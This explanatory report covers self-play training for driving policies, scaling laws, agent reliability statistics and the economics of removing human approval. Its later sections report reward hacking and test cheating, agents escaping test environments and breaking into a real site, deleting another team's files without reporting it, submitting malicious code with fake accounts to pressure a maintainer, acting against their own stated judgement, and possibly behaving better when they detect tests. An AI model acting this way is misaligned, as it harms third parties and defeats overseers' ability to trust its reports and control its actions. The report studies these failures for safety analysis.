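*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) applied this idea on a very large scale with a simulator called Gigaflow. One network with six million parameters controlled all the road users on each map, up to 150 of them, including cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each agent earned rewards for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and penalties for running red lights or accelerating harshly. The simulator gave every agent its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights,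 and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent had access to its own weights but not those of the others, so it had to be ready for bad drivers.

Most driving is uneventful, and the policy learns almost nothing from it. The training program therefore discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

One training run simulated 1.6 billion km of driving, or 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. That is about five times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by August 2026. The run cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million km. Two of the conditions that Whittlestone and colleagues set in 2021, plentiful data and sufficient computing power, are therefore easy to meet for simulated driving.

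The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three independent benchmarks without any training on them, and two of the three used scenes from recordings of real traffic. In a long simulated test, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road. This is nearly four times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, even though the simulated count includes minor incidents that would never be reported to the police. But the policy drove among copies of itself, and the simulator gave it the positions of nearby vehicles.

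In 44,097 short scenes on the Waymax benchmark, the policy had 187 collisions. The researchers judged that it was at fault in five and could have avoided those. They attributed most of the others to the benchmark's own traffic, which sometimes swerved into the car, or to scenes that began with a collision under way. Benchmarks also score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights and strongly rewards progress.

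Wu and colleagues, at the simulation company Applied Intuition, point out that Gigaflow's maps were variations on a few artificial towns and had no roadworks, crashed vehicles or people stepping out between parked cars. TerraZero adds these hazards to maps of real streets. Its policies also trained without human examples, and they learned to drive on the left where the map required it. One of them ranked first on both nuPlan's standard test and a harder one consisting of rare situations.

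### Conventions that the reward leaves out

Driving depends on conventions, unlike chess, where a winning move is good however strange it looks. Copies of one policy can settle on habits that work perfectly among themselves but confuse people. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely may drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* addressed this by tuning nine separate reward terms.

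Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried something simpler. Their reward was +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a second network, the anchor, to imitate a small sample of human driving, and added a penalty for departing from it. Training minimises

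$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\right]$$

The first term falls as the policy earns more reward. In the second, *o* is what the agent observes, τ and π are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy give to each action *a*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the anchor gives a 90% probability to waiting at a narrow gap and 10% to going, a policy that goes 90% of the time incurs a penalty of 1.76 before multiplication by λ, whereas one that goes 20% of the time incurs only 0.04. The policy can still depart from human habits where the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty applies in situations the policy reaches, including ones absent from the human sample.

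The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 scenes from Waymo's public recordings that they had not used for training. In each scene, the policy being tested drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
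| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring the self-play policy to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and using 30 hours brought no further improvement. The anchored policy also left more room, gave way at junctions and took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the policy trained by pure self-play. Its remaining collisions were milder. With pure self-play, about 50 collisions in the test changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with about one for an anchored policy. However, the anchored policies left the road about twice as often.

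The other road users in this test could not react to the policy, so the test measured whether the policy fits in with what people did, which is easier to measure than how people would respond to it. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how well such results carry over to the road. An earlier variant, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), used a large model of human driving as the anchor and also rewarded actions that were likely under that model. This made the simulated traffic more realistic than pure self-play did, but it requires a good model of human driving.

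An anchor cannot make up for everything a reward leaves out. Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained Gigaflow-style policies on a detailed map of their city, and they hope to use the policies in a real car there. On CARLA's main test routes, their policies had driving scores of about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. The policy that was better at completing routes hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, but it broke far more traffic rules.

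The researchers inspected 110 of the policy's red-light violations. In the training simulator, a traffic light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost reward for crossing the line while it was red. In about 16% of the cases, the policy hacked this reward by pulling into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line, which avoided the penalty. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not.

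The researchers did not penalize the policy for driving over the line at stop signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, no other vehicle required the car to wait. In another 24%, the car gave way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a danger.

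Scale may explain part of the gap between this policy and Gigaflow's. The policy whose red-light violations the researchers inspected had 57 years of simulated experience and a network a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. But more experience would not supply a rule that the designers left out, and the policy earned its reward as specified when it detoured round the red line. Sisask and colleagues do not know why Gigaflow's policy committed very few red-light violations under what they believe was a similar reward.

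### From lists of objects to camera images

Gigaflow's policy received more exact information about its surroundings than a real car has. *Pictura* (2026), which proposes a simulator with camera-like views, notes that hardly any car sensors could supply it. A real car has to work from images and other sensor readings, and many recent systems do this end-to-end, meaning that one network turns these readings into a planned path.

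Most end-to-end systems learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. But good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings seldom show how to get back from there. When a network that copies them makes a small error, it ends up in a position the recordings don't cover, where it makes a larger error and drifts further. More recordings help little, because good drivers keep avoiding the same situations.

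Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, address this in three stages:

1. A small teacher network learns to drive through self-play and reinforcement learning, using lists of objects as in Gigaflow.
2. A larger student network drives every vehicle in a simulator that draws a crude picture of the street, with boxes for cars and flat strips for lanes. In each situation the student reaches, the software copies the scene and lets the teacher drive on from there. The student then trains to plan the path that the teacher took.
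3. The researchers adapt the part of the student that interprets images to real camera pictures, and leave the part that plans the path unchanged.

If the student drifts towards the kerb in the second stage, its training continues from there. Its mistakes therefore supply situations that human recordings lack, and because it also drives all the other cars, it trains on their mistakes too. Only the teacher learns from rewards; the student learns by imitation because reinforcement learning on a network of that size would need an impractical amount of computing.

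On HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic scenes, the student had an average driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. The improvement came almost entirely from scenes of medium difficulty, where the score rose from 34.6 to 51.9. In the most extreme scenes it fell from 32.5 to 21.6, despite the student's practice in recovering from mistakes. With a simpler planner, the same training raised the average from 20.7 to 33.2.

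The carmaker Xiaomi used a similar division of labour in *DriveZero* (2026). Its teacher practised in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, and then a camera-only network learned from the teacher's driving and scored 46.6 on HUGSIM. On another benchmark, which uses real camera images, the network scored 95.3, while the human driver in the recordings scored 94.8.

### What is known about cars in use

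Companies reveal little about how they train the software in their cars, but several now acknowledge using reinforcement learning. The fullest account is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo trains the network that drives the cars, the Driver, by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a separate model, the Critic, evaluates its driving. The Critic also searches road recordings for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as further training data, a method closer to supervised learning.

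Waymo says that it "relied heavily on high-quality manual driving data" in the past, and that its driverless cars have since covered far more distance than its human drivers did. The company does not say how much of the Driver's skill comes from rewards and how much from examples. The car also runs a smaller network trained to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, which makes the two sources harder to separate.

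Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, began with imitation. Version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with one network trained on millions of video clips, according to Tesla North's *2024.15.15 Release Notes* (2024). Tesla's *Article 39*, a document about how the system relates to vehicle regulations, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. By April 2026, the notes for version 14.3 listed an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training and credited it with improvements in many driving situations (Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026)). The August notes for version 14.3.8, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), still included the same line.

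This suggests that training follows the same order as in language models, with imitation first and reinforcement learning as a later refinement, though Tesla has not said how large that refinement is. For version 15, released to early users in November 2026, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions by drivers. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that the company gave no starting figure, so the claim is impossible to assess.

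PlusAI combines more than 7 million miles of expert human driving with self-play. It says the safety of its lorries is "moving beyond human capability", but gives no accident figures to support this. Xiaomi says it uses the self-play configuration for real-world deployment, although self-play brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark, where simple rules govern the other cars.

Waymo and PlusAI both use a separate safety layer to check the learned policy's output. PlusAI's network proposes several paths, and the layer checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the lorry follows one. Waymo's layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo's layer is itself partly built with AI, and the company says it draws on reinforcement learning. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive said that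 competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Tartu policy's detour round the red light is the kind of behaviour such a layer should catch.

The available evidence therefore supports a modest version of the 2021 expectation. Reinforcement learning now helps train cars that drive without a human approving their decisions, but these cars also depend on human driving data, perception systems trained in other ways, and engineered checks. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much reinforcement learning improves the cars' driving.

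### Robots and fusion devices

The contribution of reinforcement learning is even harder to isolate in recent work on robots. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That figure measures the finished system, and a robot trained only to copy human demonstrations could in principle reach it too.

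The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis instead tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Reinforcement learning on code and tool use may well have contributed to that result. But it is a different achievement from learning to control a body through trial and error, as Gigaflow's policy learned to control a car.

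In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy in a simulator to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that confines hot plasma for fusion research. They then ran it on a real tokamak in Lausanne, where it held the plasma in several shapes. The policy adjusted the coils thousands of times a second, so a person could not have approved each action. Because the tokamak was a research machine, a failure would have spoiled an experiment but not harmed the public.

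### Scaling outside language models

If more computing power reliably produced better policies, companies could plan such projects the way they plan language models. Rowe and colleagues found that more self-play brought proportional gains for their driving student. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a broader test in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, training agents from scratch in two video games. Starpilot is a spaceship shooter, and Craftax is a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights. Both generate new levels, so an agent cannot succeed just by memorising one.

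The average score proved a poor basis for prediction, because points in a game need not rise steadily as an agent learns. The researchers used Elo ratings instead, the system that ranks chess players. They ran every agent on the same set of levels and treated each level as a match between two agents, which the one with the higher score won. The best rating for a given amount of computing power *C* then followed a straight line:

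$$\text{Elo}^*(C) = d\,\log_{10} C + a$$

The slope *d* was 241 in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent with ten times the computing power beats its predecessor on roughly four levels out of five. According to the fitted laws, the best way to use a tenfold increase is with a network that needs about 2.7 times as much calculation per frame and about 3.7 times as much experience. The researchers used such predictions for a run with a hundred times the computing power of the experiments used to choose their training settings, and set a record of 54.0% on Craftax.

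That is a stronger result than a curve fitted to finished experiments, because the predictions came first. But it covers only one algorithm and two games, and the trend in Craftax hid an irregularity, since the best network size shrank over part of the range as computing power grew. Zheng and colleagues link this to an effect in which progress on one skill holds back learning of another, and they therefore argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. A company training a policy for a new machine would have to test whether its own task scales predictably.

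## How far can agents trained this way be trusted?

More training makes an agent better at earning its reward. Whether it also makes the agent better at its job depends on the grader, which measures only a proxy, a checkable stand-in for what the designers want. The owner of the online shop wants a correct delivery date for every order, but the tests check perhaps a dozen dates. Code can pass by calculating dates correctly or by recognising the test dates and returning the expected answers, in which case customers would still get wrong dates.

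### Why training finds the gap

Suppose the bug is hard, and genuine attempts to fix it pass only 2% of the time. In 1% of attempts, the model instead writes code that recognises the test dates, which always passes. Out of 10,000 attempts, 198 of the 9,900 genuine ones pass, as do all 100 cheats. The average reward is 298/10,000, or about 0.03. A cheat scores 0.97 above that, while genuine attempts average 0.02, which is 0.01 below it. The update therefore makes cheating much more likely and genuine work slightly less likely, even though two thirds of the passing attempts were genuine.

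Training strengthens any behavior that scores above average, so an agent can learn to exploit flaws in the tests even though nothing in the training searches for them. The harder the task, the more likely an above-average score is to come from a shortcut, because genuine attempts fail more often. If genuine attempts passed 95% of the time, cheating would have almost no advantage over them.

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for getting closer to the finish. The agent steered its boat in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent's score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players. The simulated car that drove round the end of a red-light line exploited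 its reward in the same way.

Coding agents have more ways to cheat because they can open files and run commands. People who build training tasks told Barber and Denain that a model might look up a published solution or open later versions of the project where the bug is already fixed. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, when an agent solves a test with information it was not supposed to have and would not have in real work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It also mentions Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

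Detecting when an agent has exploited a loophole in its task usually requires a person or another language model to read through what the agent did, and both miss things. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

### How often current models cheat

The broadest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models on 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

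| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it fools a grader, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

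The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a business's choice of model matters a great deal. But the averages reveal little about where the cheating occurs. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%, and a company whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem.

Explicit rules do not reliably stop agents from cheating. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as breaking the rules or going outside the permitted scope. All five models cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway. AISI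 used a language model to detect cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

### The AISI incident

In another AISI test that same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards to measure what it could do. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

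During the run, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

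Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they described the attack as harmful. The gap between their answers and their actions varied with the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, an operator who checks an agent by asking what it would do may learn little about what it will do in the middle of a long task.

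The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours completing tasks contributed to the behaviour. They call their evidence indirect because they do not know how the developers trained the models. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, which, unlike office work, invite attacks. The incident is therefore better evidence of whether an agent respects limits under pressure to finish than of how often an ordinary business agent would harm a stranger.

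### When several agents share the work

Businesses can also divide a job among several agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to sacrifice one of the goals.

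The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the difference was about one point. But on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of copies will behave.

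In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the models, and much of this difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder on a team had one part of the program to write. Teams less often ran the finished program on real data and less often noticed that it missed patients. Agents that did notice often left the problem alone because it was outside their assignment. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

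Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The study covers only Claude models. Its score measures which of two conflicting goals the agents favoured, not how skilled they were, so a program that treated every patient would have had a perfect safety score.

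### How errors add up over a long job

If errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps correctly with probability *pⁿ*. Over 100 steps, that gives 37% at 99% accuracy per step and 90% at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate per step to a tenth turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Paying a person to check every step may then start to look like a waste of money, even though about one job in ten still goes wrong.

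Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. If *r* is the share of errors that the agent notices and fully corrects, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \left[\,1-(1-p)(1-r)\,\right]^{n}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps successfully. Correcting half of its errors raises that chance to 61%, and correcting nine out of ten raises it to 90%. Good recovery can therefore improve success as much as a large gain in accuracy, but it works only for errors that the agent can see and undo. The agent can detect a failed command from the error message, but it has no such signal when it enters a wrong delivery date. It also cannot undo the deletion of another team's only copy of a file.

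Errors are often correlated, which can make the simple formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions in one job out of 100 and gets every step of that job wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. On average it gets 99% of steps right, and it also completes 99% of its jobs.

Correlated errors do more damage when a company relies on one agent to check another. If an agent gets 1% of jobs wrong and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of those errors, only one job in 1,000 goes out wrong. A reviewer running the same model may misread the instructions in the same way and miss nearly all of them. Correlation also matters when a thousand copies of an agent work for different customers. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten fail every day and people can deal with them. If all the copies share a weakness that comes up on one day in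 100, they may run for months without failing and then all fail on the same day.

Cheating can also spread from agent to agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An error rate measured on agents working alone may therefore greatly understate the rate among agents that can read one another's work.

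### What error-free trials can prove

An average success rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the campus robot makes a dangerous mistake in 30% of its road crossings in heavy rain and never otherwise. If 1% of the test crossings take place in heavy rain, the robot crosses safely 99.7% of the time in the test. In a month when 20% of crossings take place in heavy rain, it makes a dangerous mistake in 6% of all its crossings.

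Even a perfect record leaves room for doubt. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An agent that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. If one of *n* trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

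This gives a rough way to judge whether a company has dropped human approval too early. If the robot has made 1,000 crossings without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 200 crossings a day, that rate would mean about four dangerous mistakes a week. Americans drive about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, so a self-driving car company would need about 2.4 million km without such a crash to show with the same confidence that its system does better. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so assessing their rate takes proportionally more driving.

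The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. A company that updates its model every few weeks cannot simply add the old model's clean record to the new one's. Repeating one scenario a thousand times gives little evidence about other scenarios. And if a language model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use, so even millions of clean trials could be misleading.

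### Are models improving?

Models hacked their rewards less over the year before Barber and Denain's interviews. In Gray Swan's results, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they include both companies' latest models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheats far less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash models are also smaller and cheaper, so age is not the only difference. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is about as new as Neon but cheats more than twice as often.

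In AISI's simulated attack scenarios, Anthropic's models improved, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's got worse, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also describes this increase. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

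Anthropic's improvement is also hard to interpret. The possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model would behave as intended, came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it came up much more often with the newer Anthropic models. The newer models may be more trustworthy or better at spotting tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. The fall from 60% is too large to dismiss, but it does not show how these models behave when they see no sign of a test.

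User reports cover real work, but nobody has verified them. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and only 6% as reward hacking, and rated 121 incidents as severe. These figures cannot show whether agents are becoming more reliable without a count of the jobs that went well.

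A lower rate of misbehaviour would not necessarily mean less harm. AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Also, if agents cheat half as often but do ten times as many jobs, the number of incidents rises fivefold.

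## What does a company gain by removing human approval?

A company can profit from letting an agent act alone even if it knows the agent will make more mistakes. Suppose a company that manages rented flats uses an agent to read tenants' repair requests and decide which ones need a plumber the same day. A dispatcher approves each decision before it takes effect. Without the dispatcher, the company saves wages and tenants get faster answers, but some leaks the dispatcher would have caught will run overnight. The company's choice depends partly on who pays for the water damage.

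### Wages, speed and scale

If a dispatcher costs $60 an hour and spends four minutes on each request, approval adds $4 to every decision. Approval also limits growth, because one dispatcher can handle only 15 requests an hour. Without it, the company can handle more requests by running more copies of the agent, and pays only for the computing.

Investors are mostly interested in the larger saving from not paying wages for the work itself. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was likely to estimate its potential market at more than $30 trillion a year. The estimate covers all the work that AI models could complete, not just what businesses spend on software. By comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares, had a combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in 2025.

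A business saves those wages only if nobody has to redo or closely check the agent's work. A founder from San Jose, interviewed for 第一财经's *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026), gets more done with a core team of two and Anthropic's coding agent than with the team of 20 employed two years ago. The founder attributes the change partly to agents, but still assigns tasks, checks results and deals with exceptions. 第一财经 warns against treating the value of human work as future revenue for AI companies, since customers, cloud providers and makers of specialised software will keep much of it.

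In January 2026, SemiAnalysis expected AI to help consultants and software engineers in the near term without replacing them, but thought short, repetitive work such as call-centre jobs was more exposed. Models have improved a great deal since then, but task length still matters for approval, because a four-minute check adds proportionally far more to the cost of a five-minute task than to that of a week's work.

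Approval also takes time. A tenant who reports a leak at 2 a.m. may wait until the dispatcher arrives at 8, while an agent that doesn't need approval could respond immediately. If a job needs 30 approvals and a busy employee takes ten minutes to give each one, the agent spends five hours waiting, even if its own work takes half an hour.

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) describes an agent's decision as a constrained optimisation problem, a search for the best option among those allowed. Limiting what the agent may decide alone removes options, so the best one left may be worse. The mathematics is correct, but "best" here means best by the agent's own objective. If that objective is a flawed proxy, more freedom also gives the agent more ways to exploit the flaw. Yang and Zhai call for a balance between decision quality and safety.

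Companies also gain data when people use their systems. SemiAnalysis credits user data with helping Cursor and its rival Windsurf train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Removing approval lets a company collect more cases, but the company loses the dispatcher's verdict on each one, which would make good training data. It may then learn of a mistake only when a tenant complains.

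### An illustrative decision rule

The gains and losses fit into a simple rule. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe how any particular company decides. A company profits from removing approval when

$$c + d > (p_A - p_H)\cdot L\cdot s$$

where:

- *c* is the cost of reviewing one decision.
- *d* is the cost of the delay that the review causes.
- *p* with the index *A* is the error rate when the agent acts alone.
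- *p* with the index *H* is the error rate with human approval.
- *L* is the loss from one error.
- *s* is the share of that loss that the company bears.

Suppose review costs $4 per decision and delay costs $1, so removing human approval saves the company $5 per decision. Without approval, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and each error causes $5,000 of damage. The extra expected loss is 0.004 × $5,000 = $20 per decision. A company that bears all of this loss is $15 worse off per decision. It profits from removing approval only if it bears less than a quarter of the extra loss, or $5.

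Now suppose the company bears 10% of the damage, because tenants and their neighbours have to replace their own belongings. It saves $5, pays $2 in extra damage and comes out $3 ahead. The other $18 is an external cost, the part of the harm from an error that falls on people other than the company that deployed the system. Over 100,000 requests a year, the company gains $300,000 and other people lose $1.8 million. This can happen without anyone at the company being careless or misinformed, because a manager who knew every number exactly would reach the same decision by applying the rule.

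Solving the rule for the agent's error rate gives the level below which removal becomes profitable:

$$p_A^{*} = p_H + \frac{c+d}{L\cdot s}$$

| Share of the loss the company bears | Removal pays once the agent's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% |

If better training cuts the agent's error rate to 0.2%, the extra expected loss falls to $5, which equals the saving. A company that bears the whole loss then breaks even. If the error rate falls any further, removing approval is a net gain for the company and everyone else combined.

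Before that point, progress can do harm. Suppose the agent's error rate starts at 1.6% and halves every year. It takes three years to reach 0.2%, but a company that bears 10% of the loss will remove approval once the rate falls below 1.1%, after about six and a half months, which is almost two and a half years too early. This makes the 2021 prediction more precise. Technical progress determines when removing approval becomes profitable for the company, and external costs determine how much earlier that is than the best date for everyone. Liability law and insurance can bring the two dates closer by making the company bear more of the loss.

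As the agent improves, the company may also want to let it make more dangerous decisions. If an error caused $50,000 of damage instead of $5,000, the agent's error rate would have to fall below 0.11% before removing human approval produced a net benefit for everyone combined. An agent that can handle dripping taps without approval may therefore still need a person to approve its decisions about gas leaks.

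### Who bears the rest of the loss?

Yang and Zhai argue that people who hand decisions to an agent, such as car owners who let an AI drive, implicitly accept responsibility for its errors. In the rule's terms, this assumes that *s* is 100%. But a pedestrian hit by the car hasn't agreed to this, and the owner's acceptance of responsibility doesn't ensure that anyone compensates the pedestrian.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, also criticizes the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public for treating harms such as rogue agents and job losses as possible costs to the company, without estimating the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly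 flagged. Fraud detection usually uses ordinary prediction, not reinforcement learning, but an agent can also harm people other than those who deploy it.

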